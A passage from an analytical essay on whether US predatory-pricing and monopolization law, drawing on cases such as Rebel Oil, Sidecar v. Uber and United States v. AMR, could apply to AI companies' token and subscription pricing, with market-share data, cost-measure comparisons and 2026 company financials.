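Coding assistants would be a narrower market. The rivals include Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, as well as companies that build assistants on other developers' models. Programmers may well regard a general chatbot as a poor substitute. To test this, a court could check whether programmers moved to another coding tool or to a general model when a company changed its billing or ended a contract, as Microsoft did when it cancelled Claude Code subscriptions. The supply side is a greater obstacle to defining this market, because any developer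 with a capable general model can build a coding assistant around it. Under *Rebel Oil*, a court would probably include the developers that could do so quickly.

The fourth candidate market, consumer chatbots, includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta's assistant. Most versions of the test don't work on a free product, because 5% of zero is zero. A court could instead ask whether a monopolist could profitably tighten the limits on free use or add advertising. For paid plans, it could run the ordinary test with a price increase from $20 to $21. Useful evidence would include cancellations after a price change and the number of people who already use several chatbots. Search engines might also belong in the market if people return to them when a chatbot gets worse.

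Kharazian (2026) reported in February that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Businesses with two suppliers can move work between them easily, which would make the two companies close competitors. But Kharazian noted that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. In that case, each company could raise its price to its own group of users without losing many to the other. Businesses might also be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. Records of individual requests would show which explanation is right, and a plaintiff could demand them from the sellers and their large customers.

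### How large the AI companies' shares are

There are no official statistics on token sales. The available figures come from surveys and payment records, which measure different things. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) asked businesses which models they used in working systems rather than trials, and its December report estimated spending. Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed large companies in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Ramp counts the companies that use its cards and invoices to pay each provider, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) explains, and publishes updates such as *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

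| Measure | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business use in production | Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending on models | Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Large companies' AI spending | After May 2025 | About 56% | — | — | a16z |
| Ramp customers paying the provider | April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | — | The Decoder |
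| Ramp customers paying the provider | August 2026 | — | 43.8% | — | Ramp |

Only the first three rows are market shares in the legal sense. Ramp counts a company that pays two providers once for each, so its percentages can add up to more than 100. Data from the research firm Yipit, cited by a16z, show that about 85% of some 1,000 medium-sized and large companies used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Counting customers also gives a small firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions. According to Roytburg, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and none of the figures in the table cover consumers.

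The best-known market share figure for consumer chatbots comes from Musk's companies, which alleged that OpenAI had 80% of the market in August 2025. They are litigants who chose both the market and the number, so a court would want evidence for each.

OpenAI's share is 27% in one of the two spending surveys and about 56% in the other, so they cannot both describe the same market. The difference probably comes from who answered and which spending each survey covered. A court would have better data, because the parties would have to hand over their sales records.

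A court would still have to choose whether to measure market share by revenue or by tokens, and the choice matters most when one seller is much cheaper. Roytburg gave average prices on Ramp in September 2026 of 68 cents per million tokens overall, 48 cents for OpenAI and 90 cents for Anthropic. If those two were the only sellers, the averages would imply that OpenAI sold about 52% of the tokens but received 37% of the revenue. A company accused of selling too cheaply will have a larger share if the court counts tokens. The plaintiff can argue that revenue understates the defendant's position because the price is artificially low. The defendant can reply that a token from a small model is not equivalent to one from a frontier model.

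Sales through resellers also make market share harder to measure. ARCO directly operated only 15 of the 53 stations that carried its name, and those 15 had 11.5% of the Las Vegas market. The other 38 belonged to dealers. The court counted all 53, which gave ARCO a 44% share, because Rebel accused the largest dealer of conspiring with ARCO and had statements from other dealers that ARCO controlled their prices. When a cloud company resells an AI developer's model, the plaintiff would similarly have to show why those sales count toward the developer's share, for example because the developer sets the final price.

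### What shares courts have accepted

Beezer wrote that courts usually presume a share under 50% is too small for actual monopolization, and that most presume 30% is too small for attempted monopolization. ARCO's 44% was enough for an attempt claim, provided that entry barriers were high and rivals could not expand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that even when defendants had 60% to 70% of the market, courts found monopoly power in some cases but not in others.

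By Menlo's figures, Anthropic could face a claim of attempted monopolization in the market for all models. Its 54% share of coding would just pass the minimum for actual monopolization if a court accepted so narrow a market. OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21% would be too small for either claim, but a16z put OpenAI's share at 56%, which would be large enough for both.

Shares have also moved quickly, which favours the defendant. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. OpenAI could easily argue from this that it never had the power to exclude competitors. Anthropic, which gained much of the share OpenAI lost, could cite that decline as evidence that its own lead may not last. A plaintiff would reply that below-cost pricing can change shares just as quickly, and that the relevant share is the one the defendant would have after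 rivals gave up.

### Why ARCO's rivals defeated Rebel's claim

Market share is indirect evidence of monopoly power. The legal test is whether the defendant could raise prices across the market by cutting its own output. Rivals can prevent this by increasing theirs. Suppose companies sell 100 trillion tokens a month at $10 per million, and each 1% fall in total output raises the price by 2%. The largest seller supplies 40 trillion tokens and earns $2 per million above its running costs, or $80 million a month. It then cuts its output to 35 trillion. If its rivals don't respond, the price rises to $11 and the seller's earnings rise to $105 million. If the rivals add 4 trillion tokens, the price reaches only $10.20 and the seller earns $77 million, which is less than it earned before the cut.

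Rebel had a good deal of evidence that ARCO had harmed competition. ARCO supplied Las Vegas and Los Angeles from the same refinery, so Rebel's experts compared its prices in the two cities, adjusting for transport. They found that ARCO charged 6 to 14 cents a gallon less in Las Vegas between 1985 and 1989, and at times 10 cents or more below its marginal cost. Rebel said 37 competitors left the market. During two periods between September 1989 and April 1991, ARCO's Las Vegas prices were 4 to 19 cents above those in Los Angeles. The experts calculated that ARCO recouped more than $14 million without losing market share.

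Rebel still lost its section 2 claim without a trial. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a jury could find high entry barriers, because Nevada had barred oil refiners from opening stations in 1987 and only two small competitors had entered after 1988. But existing competitors had grown. Texaco had acquired or signed up 40 stations from companies that were leaving or bankrupt, and Southland, which owned 7-Eleven, had added 32 stores. Rebel objected that these stations were already in the market, so the takeovers added no capacity. The court answered that stations only distribute gasoline. If ARCO cut its sales, rivals could ship more through the pipeline from Los Angeles, so Rebel had to show that ARCO controlled the wholesale supply.

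A company that sells coding assistants built on other developers' models is in the same position as those gasoline stations. If it tried to raise prices, its competitors could buy more tokens from the same developers. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that the defendant controlled the supply of suitable models, or of the computers that run them. Even the loss of several assistant companies would be weak evidence of monopoly power if the survivors could buy as many tokens as they wanted.

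Rebel also answered that ARCO's competitors could have expanded but chose not to, because years of low prices had taught them to follow ARCO's increases. Rebel called this a "disciplined oligopoly". The Ninth Circuit held that section 2 does not cover it. A member of an oligopoly can raise prices only if the others go along, and the statute applies to one company that has, or is close to having, the power to raise them alone. The Seventh Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Indiana Grocery* (1989). Beezer acknowledged that this leaves a gap in the Sherman Act and said that only Congress could fill it.

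The result is hard on plaintiffs. Buyers pay the same high price whether one company imposes it or several follow a leader, and Rebel had evidence that prices were already high. But a rule that treated parallel prices as proof of monopoly power would expose every large company in a concentrated industry to lawsuits, including those that had only matched a competitor's price.

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed for recoupment through an oligopoly in *Brooke Group* because that case arose under the Robinson-Patman Act, which prohibits price discrimination that may lessen competition. Rebel had also sued under that Act, and the Ninth Circuit revived that claim because the evidence of matched price increases, which had failed under section 2, was enough to create a factual dispute over whether ARCO had a reasonable prospect of enforcing oligopoly prices. The trial court later ruled for ARCO again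 before trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 1998.

The gap is wider for AI companies than it was for ARCO because the Robinson-Patman Act probably doesn't apply to tokens. *Rebel Oil* binds the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

### What changed between Sidecar's two complaints

Sidecar sued Uber, which had 60% to 75% of the market in each city where Sidecar had operated. Lyft had nearly all the rest. In its first amended complaint, Sidecar alleged that Uber and Lyft had moved towards "classic duopoly behavior". It argued that Lyft, weakened by years of selling rides below cost, would follow Uber's price increases to recover its own losses. Judge Spero dismissed the claim on January 21, 2020, because Sidecar had described two companies keeping prices high together, but he gave Sidecar permission to try again.

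In its new complaint, Sidecar argued that Lyft could not expand because Uber had a larger network. Passengers prefer the app with more drivers because they wait less, and drivers prefer the app with more passengers because they spend less time idle. Lyft could therefore overcome Uber's alleged advantage only with much deeper discounts. Sidecar added that Uber charged passengers different prices according to how much they seemed willing to pay.

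At a hearing in April 2020, Uber's lawyer said that any customers Uber lost by raising prices would simply go to Lyft, whose market share had grown over the previous decade. Spero doubted that Lyft would gain nobody, but he suggested the question was one of degree, Courthouse News reported. He said Uber could still have monopoly power if it dropped 10,000 drivers and Lyft could add only one.

On May 1 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claims proceed. It relied on the allegations that Lyft was unable to undercut Uber, and gave no weight to those that Lyft had no incentive to, because they still described an oligopoly. Law Street Media's *Court Rules that Uber Must Face Antitrust Suit* quotes the key finding that Uber could plausibly increase the amount it kept from each ride, by raising fares or paying drivers less, while network effects stopped Lyft or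 a new company from taking its market share. The same facts made recoupment plausible.

No court tested those allegations against evidence. In August 2021 Sidecar withdrew its claims and gave up the right to refile them, which normally indicates a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival* (2021). At a later stage of the case, Lyft's past growth could have caused Sidecar the same problem that Texaco's growth had caused Rebel.

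Flywheel, a San Francisco taxi company, did worse with a similar case. Its 2016 suit alleged that Uber had 70% of the local market and was covering its losses with a $25 billion "war chest" from investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Dodges Another Antitrust Suit Claiming Predatory Pricing* (2020). Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the antitrust claims in March 2020 but gave Flywheel one last chance to improve them, according to the case history in Law360's *Desoto Cab Company, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*. He dismissed most of the suit in November 2021, finding that Flywheel had not adequately alleged barriers to new competitors or to the expansion of existing ones, and pointed to Lyft, according to Daily Journal's *Judge tosses antitrust lawsuit against Uber* (2021). The parties settled the rest the following month on confidential terms, Bloomberg Law's *Uber Resolves San Francisco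 Cab Company's Predatory Pricing Suit* (2021) reported.

Two judges of the same court reached opposite results about the same defendant and main rival. Flywheel's complaint failed even though it alleged a large market share and heavy losses funded by investors, while Sidecar's survived because Sidecar explained why Lyft could not take Uber's customers.

### What a complaint against an AI company would need to say

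A plaintiff suing an AI company would have to give that explanation for every significant rival it expected to remain. If OpenAI were the defendant, the complaint would have to address at least Anthropic and Google, as well as the companies that run open-weight models if they belong to the market. It would need to allege that if OpenAI raised its prices or restricted its sales, these companies together could not serve enough of the departing customers to bring the price back down.

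Sidecar's reason does not apply easily to AI models. A business that buys tokens through an API does not wait less when other businesses use the same model, and it may wait longer if the computers are busy. Chatbots and coding tools might improve as a company learns from how people use them, but a plaintiff would have to show that this advantage was large and that rivals with fewer users could not match it.

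A shortage of computing capacity is a more promising argument. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) listed such a shortage among the threats to Anthropic's lead in May 2026. A rival whose machines are all busy cannot accept many new customers, whatever price they offer. The plaintiff would have to state in the complaint how much spare capacity each rival had, how long it would take to add more, and why it couldn't rent any. The last point would be difficult because, if the defendant cut its output, others might be able to rent some of the computers it no longer needed, unless it owned them or had tied them up in long contracts.

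Recent growth would also count against the plaintiff. *Rebel Oil* treats past expansion as a substitute for a direct measurement of spare capacity, and the proportion of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April 2026 to 43.8% in August, despite the shortage. Those figures count customers, not tokens, so the plaintiff could argue that Anthropic had signed up many small accounts without being able to serve large ones. It would be harder to show that Google lacked spare capacity, because Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. The plaintiff might allege that Google had committed its capacity to its own products and to existing cloud customers. The plaintiff would need facts that made this plausible to survive a motion to dismiss, and would need Google's records to win.

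Allegations about motive would add little. A plaintiff might allege that all the AI companies have lost money, that their investors want profits and that none of them would start another price war. This may be a realistic account of how token prices could rise, but it closely resembles Sidecar's first theory about Lyft, which Spero rejected.

A plaintiff who waited until prices had risen could try to prove monopoly power directly by showing both restricted output and prices above the competitive level. That evidence did not exist in September 2026. The average price businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The strongest contrary evidence was that Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year, but a company can charge more for a product customers prefer without controlling what its rivals charge. Kharazian told Roytburg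 that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI took a growing share of tokens.

### The alleged agreement to slow AI development

An oligopoly that fixed prices by agreement would fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 allege an agreement on the pace of development, not on prices. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that most of the coordination they describe took place in public on a single day. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed in response.

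Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before it started. The plaintiffs will presumably rely on that statement to support their allegation that the exchange amounted to an agreement, though a court could read the exchange as four executives expressing similar views about policy.

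Even if the plaintiffs proved it, they would not have proved coordination on price, because companies can agree on one aspect of their business and compete hard on another. The report of their complaint describes no agreement on token or subscription prices, and OpenAI's average price on Ramp fell 38% between August 1 and early September.

A slowdown could still make it easier to keep prices high later. Each new model gives customers a reason to switch and gives its developer a reason to cut the price of older ones. If the leading companies released new models less often, their products and market shares might become more stable, which would make it easier for them to follow one another's prices. A predatory pricing plaintiff could use proof of the agreement to argue that the companies could coordinate and had done so before. But unless the plaintiff could also show an agreement on prices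 or a conspiracy to monopolize, it would still have to prove that one of the companies could raise the market price alone.

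## Choosing the measure of cost

A plaintiff who has defined a market must next show that the price was below cost. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court left the lower courts to choose the measure of cost, and their choice can determine the outcome of a case about token prices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company charges $1.50 per million tokens. Costs that rise with use, such as electricity and chips rented by the hour, come to $1.25. Extra computing capacity, reserved for the customers the company hopes to win at this price, adds $0.50. Training the model adds $1.00 when spread over all the tokens the company expects to sell.

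| Measure | What it includes | Cost per million tokens | Result at a price of $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variable cost | Serving costs | $1.25 | Gain of $0.25 |
| Average avoidable cost | Serving costs and added capacity | $1.75 | Loss of $0.25 |
| Long-run average incremental cost | Serving costs, added capacity and training | $2.75 | Loss of $1.25 |

On sales of 100 trillion tokens, the company makes $25 million if the court uses average variable cost. It loses $25 million under average avoidable cost and $125 million under long-run average incremental cost.

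### Marginal cost and its substitute

In *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (1975), Areeda and Turner proposed that courts presume a monopolist's price is predatory if it is below marginal cost, unless it still covers average total cost. They chose marginal cost because a firm decides how much to sell by comparing it with the revenue from one more unit. Fixed costs such as interest and property taxes don't affect that decision, because the firm owes them however much it sells. A firm that prices below marginal cost loses money on at least part of its output and could reduce the loss by selling less. Its rivals may then fail for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

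They admitted that a price at marginal cost can also do harm. In a recession, a monopolist with plenty of money could charge that price until an equally efficient but poorer rival went bankrupt. They accepted the risk because any higher floor would also protect inefficient rivals and would be hard for courts to calculate.

Ordinary business accounts don't show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner proposed average variable cost as a substitute. The two can differ widely for tokens. When a data centre has idle machines, one more request costs little beyond electricity, so marginal cost is below average variable cost. When the machines are full, producing more tokens requires more chips, and marginal cost rises above average variable cost. A court using average variable cost would then allow some prices that are below marginal cost. Areeda and Turner accepted this because a firm with no spare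 capacity can't easily take on its rivals' customers. That reasoning is weaker when an AI company can rent more machines.

### What the later measures add

Average variable cost is averaged over everything the firm sells, so profits on its old business can hide losses on the sales that hurt a rival. The Justice Department's *Competition and Monopoly* (2008) gives an example. A dominant firm makes 1,500 units at a variable cost of $8 each. When a rival arrives, it makes another 500 at $10 each and sells all 2,000 for $9.50 each. Its average variable cost is now $8.50, so its price appears profitable, but it loses 50 cents on each of the extra 500 units.

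Average avoidable cost covers only those 500 units. It includes every cost, fixed or variable, that the firm would have avoided by not making them, so a factory extension counts if the firm built it for the extra output. It leaves out money the firm had already spent and could not get back. In its report, the Justice Department preferred this measure whenever it could identify the disputed sales, and otherwise usually favored average variable cost. The Department withdrew the report in May 2009, but a plaintiff can still use its economic reasoning.

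Long-run average incremental cost also includes what the firm spent earlier to develop the product. In *Predatory Pricing: Strategic Theory and Legal Policy*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan (2000) argued that no other cost measure works for software. Another download costs almost nothing, so a software company could give its program away without pricing it below a short-run measure of cost. They would presume that a price below average avoidable cost is unlawful. If the price fell between average avoidable cost and long-run average incremental cost, the defendant would have to offer a legitimate explanation, which the plaintiff would have to overcome.

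The Justice Department objected that a seller in that range may be acting sensibly. Once it has paid for development, it is better off selling at any price above its remaining costs than not selling at all. The argument from software is also weaker for tokens, because every request uses electricity and computing time. A short-run test can therefore detect a token price below the cost of inference, though it will miss one that covers inference but not training.

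### Which measures the federal courts accept

Most federal appeals courts use marginal cost or average variable cost. In *United States of America vs. AMR Corporation* (2001), the federal district court in Kansas cited decisions from eight circuits that did so. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, only the Eleventh Circuit still used average total cost, a firm's total costs divided by its output. The Justice Department explains that the Sixth Circuit changed its approach in a later airline case, *Spirit Airlines*.

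| Circuit | Approach | Effect on the $1.50 token price |
|---|---|---|
| First, Second, Third, Fifth, Seventh, Eighth, Ninth | Marginal cost or average variable cost | Above cost if the court uses average variable cost |
| Sixth | Below average variable cost, the defendant must justify the price; between that and average total cost, the plaintiff must prove predation | The plaintiff could still try to prove predation |
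| Tenth | Any accurate substitute for marginal cost | Possibly below cost |
| Eleventh | Average total cost | Below cost |

Edlin (2018), in *Predatory Pricing*, thinks the Supreme Court was wise to leave the measure of cost open. He sees comparing price with cost as a way to detect that a seller gave up profit, and would let the plaintiff choose whichever measure the available data support. But a company has to set its prices before anyone sues. If a plaintiff can later pick from several measures, the company can be safe only by pricing above the highest of them.

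### American's response at Dallas

The most detailed appeals court ruling on these alternatives concerns Dallas/Fort Worth airport, where American Airlines carried 70.2% of boarding passengers in May 2000. Between 1995 and 1997, Vanguard, Western Pacific and SunJet began flying there at much lower fares. Low-cost airlines could afford to charge less. American estimated that flying one seat one mile cost it 8.54 cents and cost ValuJet, another low-cost airline, 4.32 cents. American also worried that one of the newcomers would build a small hub at Dallas. According to *The American Airlines Case* (Edlin and Farrell, 2002), ValuJet had done that in Atlanta and cost Delta $232 million in revenue.

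American at first matched the low fares on a limited number of seats. It then added flights, switched to larger planes and sold more of its seats cheaply, overriding its planning models, which had predicted the extra capacity would be unprofitable. Its average fare on the Wichita route fell from about $100 to about $60, and its monthly passengers roughly doubled to more than 10,000. The low-cost airline on each route eventually left. American then reduced its flights and raised its fares, and from mid-1998 to mid-1999 the average Wichita fare was between $100 and $123.

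The federal government sued American in 1999 over routes to Wichita, Kansas City, Colorado Springs and Long Beach. It argued that the added capacity made no business sense unless it drove the newcomers out, and that American hoped to profit from a reputation for predation. But nobody disputed that American's revenue exceeded its average variable cost on each route as a whole, so the government needed another measure. Its expert devised four tests from American's internal accounts. The trial court rejected all of them and ruled for American without a trial. The Tenth Circuit affirmed in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003), in an opinion by Judge Lucero.

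### Why the four cost tests failed

Tests Two and Three compared a route's revenue with the costs assigned to it in accounts that covered 97% to 99% of American's total costs. These included the costs of its flight academy and general advertising, which the accounting system divided among the routes by formula. American would have kept paying many of these costs even if it had abandoned a route. Lucero concluded that the tests effectively used average total cost, which *Brooke Group* had implicitly ruled out by referring to incremental cost.

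American itself used these accounts to compare its routes. Edlin and Farrell suggest it may have had a good reason, because some costs that look fixed rise with use. For example, extra flights can overload baggage handling, and passengers bear the delay until the airline hires more staff. The government doesn't seem to have made this argument.

Test One checked whether a route's profit fell after American added capacity. Lucero objected that the test treated lost profit as a cost. In his example, a route brings in $20.6 million and costs $18 million to run. An extra flight costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, but it takes $600,000 of revenue from the other flights. The route's profit drops from $2.6 million to $2.5 million, so the flight would fail Test One even though it brought in twice what it cost.

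That example can also support the government. The flight raised the airline's total revenue by only $400,000 but added $500,000 in costs, so the airline was worse off. Edlin would count the lost revenue as a cost of expanding and calls the Tenth Circuit's reasoning muddled. By 2008 the Justice Department had come to agree with the court. Counting lost revenue would require a judge to work out what the firm could have earned at a different price, and almost any price cut reduces the revenue from existing customers. Under the court's approach, an AI company that lowered its price for everyone would not have to count the discount to its existing customers as a cost.

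Test Four compared the revenue from additional passengers with the average avoidable cost of the added capacity. The trial court dismissed it as another test of lost profit. The Tenth Circuit disagreed and accepted the comparison in principle, but found that the government had not carried it out. The government's figures included the costs of ticket agents, arrival agents, ramp workers and security staff. These costs did not rise in proportion to flights, and the accounting system also assigned them by formula. When American objected, the government's expert removed other costs, such as reservations and dispatch, but left these in. The test therefore included costs that American could not have avoided.

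The government also counted the cost of owning the aircraft, but the trial court considered that cost fixed because American had moved planes it already had. Edlin and Farrell reply that American could have flown those planes on other routes or leased them out. Lucero noted that the industry traditionally treats the cost of owning aircraft as fixed, but he rejected Test Four because of the shared staff.

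The trial court had gone further and required proof that American priced the whole route below cost, because the government had defined each route as a market. The court also cited a letter, which the Justice Department had sent American by mistake, in which Hovenkamp warned the department that other measures would be "severe departures from existing case law". The Tenth Circuit was more open to alternatives. It said that relying only on average variable cost "may obscure the nature of a particular predatory scheme", but it required any substitute to be accurate and reliable on the facts of the case.

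### How the court treated added capacity

The government also argued that its complaint was about capacity as well as price. Both courts replied that price and output are inseparable, so the government still had to prove below-cost pricing. An AI plaintiff who complained that a rival had flooded the market with computing power would probably have to prove the same thing.

Edlin and Farrell show why adding capacity can lose money even when every flight appears profitable. An airline runs one flight with 100 seats at a cost of $5,000. It sells 75 seats at $100 and makes $2,500. It then adds an identical flight, and the two together carry 120 passengers. Revenue is $12,000 and cost is $10,000, so the average cost per passenger is $83 and the route still makes money. But the second flight added $5,000 in cost and only 45 passengers, or $111 per additional passenger, each of whom paid $100.

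Reserved computing capacity can have the same effect if the extra machines are partly idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) calculates that running one open-weight model on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $15.25 per million tokens when the chip receives one request per second. The cost per token falls steeply as the chip handles more requests. A plaintiff who could show that a company added machines to support a price cut, and that those machines were then partly idle, would have the evidence the government lacked in the Dallas case. The plaintiff would need contracts and usage logs that tied particular machines to the disputed sales.

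### Sorting an AI company's costs

An AI company may use the same computers to train models, conduct research and answer requests. Records of which jobs ran on which chips would be much better evidence than a formula that divides up the total bill. Even then, the cost of a token is an average over very different kinds of work. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) assumes that providers can learn what a task costs them only by serving requests.

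The table gives the most likely treatment of each cost under the three measures.

| Cost | Average variable cost | Average avoidable cost | Long-run average incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips rented by the hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips the company already owned | Wear from use only | Disputed | Yes |
| Capacity reserved for the disputed sales | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
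| Customer support | The part that grows with use | The part the disputed sales required | Yes |
| Training the model on sale | No | No, if already complete | Yes |
| General research | No | No | No |

Electricity cost clearly varies with use, but not strictly with the number of tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the energy a request needs regardless of the answer's length from the energy each further step of output adds. A million tokens in short answers can therefore use more electricity than a million in long ones, so an expert estimating the cost would have to use the defendant's actual mix of requests.

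*From Hype to ROI* (2026) treats chip rental as a recurring operating cost, which supports counting the rent as a variable cost. A defendant with a three-year lease would answer that it can't avoid the rent by selling fewer tokens next month. Whether the company owns or rents its chips matters more than the length of the lease. *Humains-Junior* (2025) puts the rent for one Nvidia A100 chip at $3.67 an hour. Buying a $10,000 chip and using it for two years costs about $0.57 an hour, plus $0.15 for electricity. Once the company has paid for the chip, only the electricity cost depends on whether the chip runs, so an owner's variable cost per hour is about one twenty-fourth of a renter's.

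*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual way to cost an owned chip, which is to add depreciation, electricity and maintenance. A court would have to split the depreciation into variable and fixed parts. The Justice Department cites a Second Circuit rule that depreciation from use is variable and depreciation from obsolescence is fixed. AI chips probably lose most of their value because better ones appear, so that rule would exclude most of their depreciation from average variable cost. Edlin and Farrell's argument about aircraft would support counting more, because a seller that uses a chip to serve cheap tokens gives up the rent it could have earned from someone else. That rent is easier to estimate for chips than for most equipment because chips have an active rental market. Ignoring it would make the legality of a price depend on whether the seller bought its machines or rented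 them. Still, a plaintiff would have to overcome the trial court's reasoning about planes American Airlines already owned.

The cost of reserved capacity is the $0.50 that separates the first two measures in the invented example. A company that reserved machines to serve customers at the new price could have avoided this cost by not making those sales. The company may reply that it wanted the machines for training, or for growth it expected whatever price it charged. Areeda and Turner opposed any rule against predatory investment for a similar reason, which was that excess capacity usually has an innocent cause, such as demand that grew less than the firm expected. The dates and stated purpose of the contracts would therefore be important evidence.

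A plaintiff limited to average variable cost might still get the $0.50 included. Areeda and Turner suggested, as a practical rule, treating costs a firm charges as current expenses as variable and costs it depreciates as fixed. Reservation fees that the company expenses each month would then count, raising average variable cost to $1.75. The rule would also make training a variable cost if the company expenses it in the year it happens, even though that cost doesn't rise with sales. In that case, a court would probably apply the definition of a variable cost rather than follow the bookkeeping.

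Avoidable cost includes the support staff the company hired for the new customers. It excludes a share of the existing support department, for the same reason that the ticket agents did not belong in Test Four. Research that serves many future models is like American's flight academy, because no particular token sale caused it, although an investor would want prices to cover it eventually.

The argument for counting training costs is that a model is useless without training, and a company that never recovers those costs can't stay in business. The argument against is that the money is already spent once training ends, so cutting sales of the finished model would save none of it. The training cost per token also depends on a sales forecast. If training cost $500 million and the company expects to sell 500 trillion tokens, the training cost is $1.00 per million tokens. If a lower price doubles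 its sales, that figure falls to $0.50, so the price cut lowers the cost that a court would compare the price with.

A plaintiff can answer that training is closer to a regular operating expense than to building a factory, because companies keep training new models. A company that replaces its model every six months decides three times in 18 months whether to pay for another. Areeda and Turner accepted that more costs become variable as the period grows, and American classified costs as variable over an 18-month horizon in its own accounts.

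Whether that argument works depends on what the company would otherwise have done, because under average avoidable cost the plaintiff must show that the disputed sales caused the training expense. If the company would otherwise have left the market, it would have avoided training the later models. If it would have charged a normal price and sold fewer tokens, it would probably have trained them anyway. A short model life makes training a recurring cost, but that alone doesn't make it avoidable. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that the company trained a particular model only to offer it below cost.

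**Free users.** In a market for consumer chatbots, free tokens are sales at a price of zero, and including them lowers the average price and adds the cost of serving them. In a market for API access, they are a different product. A defendant would call them advertising, but Areeda and Turner found advertising hard to classify because it attracts both current and future sales. The trial court in the American Airlines case required a plaintiff to show that the full product line sold below cost, so losses on the free version alone probably wouldn't be enough if paying subscribers covered the cost of both versions.

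**Discounted computing from an investor.** Suppose a cloud company owns shares in an AI developer and charges it $1 for computing that other customers buy for $2. The developer would count its cost as $1, because that is what it pays and a lower cost is normally a legitimate advantage. A plaintiff would use $2 if the developer could have resold the computing at that price, or if it gave the investor shares in return for the discount, since the shares would then be part of the payment. If the contract prohibits resale and the discount reflects only the size of the order, $1 is the better figure.

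### When an introductory price is a defence

Areeda and Turner recognized that a firm's costs may fall as it grows, so they compared its price with the cost it "reasonably anticipated" reaching within a reasonable time. They were less willing to allow low prices meant only to attract customers. They thought a newcomer might need such prices to become known, but a monopolist's customers already know its product. The Justice Department took a similar view, though it accepted that a firm with a monopoly in one product might still be learning how to make a new one.

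Bolton and colleagues would also require the defendant to show that the extra sales plausibly improved efficiency and that it could recover its losses through lower costs or a better product, without weakening its rivals. If the plaintiff suggested a less harmful way to get the same benefit, the defendant would have to show why it would not have worked.

Suppose the company in the example sells 20 trillion tokens a month at $1.50 per million tokens, with an avoidable cost of $1.75. It loses $5 million a month, or $15 million in three months. Its sales then rise to 50 trillion tokens a month, its machines fill up and its avoidable cost drops to $1.30. It now earns $10 million a month and recovers the loss in six weeks without raising its price. If it had forecast this in writing before the price cut, the defence would be convincing.

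The technical evidence partly supports the defence. *Humains-Junior* estimates that processing 8 to 16 requests together, instead of one at a time, cuts the cost of 1,000 tokens from about 2.3 cents to 0.2 cents on the same rented chip. But a seller can save this way only while its machines have room for more requests. A large AI company that already fills its machines saves much less by adding customers than a small one does, so the defence weakens as the seller approaches the market power that a section 2 claim requires.

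Savings from experience are harder to connect to a low price. Research that the company would have done anyway may make a model cheaper to run, and new chips reduce costs for everyone who buys them. Areeda and Turner would let a defendant rely on such savings if it reasonably expected them, but Bolton and colleagues would allow this only if the below-cost sales helped to bring the savings about. Under either approach, a company that expects to replace a model in six months can't justify its price by forecasting that the cost of running the model will fall below that price in a year. It would have to show that the savings carry over to the next model.

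## Comparing token prices with cost

At the end of 2026, the best public evidence on what tokens cost to supply comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts because it plans to sell shares on the stock market. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, covered the first half of the year, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources.

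Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's amended accounts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, adds the company's spending on computing. The OpenAI figures come from American newspapers, as relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
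|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | — |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |
| Operating result without stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, donation charges | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

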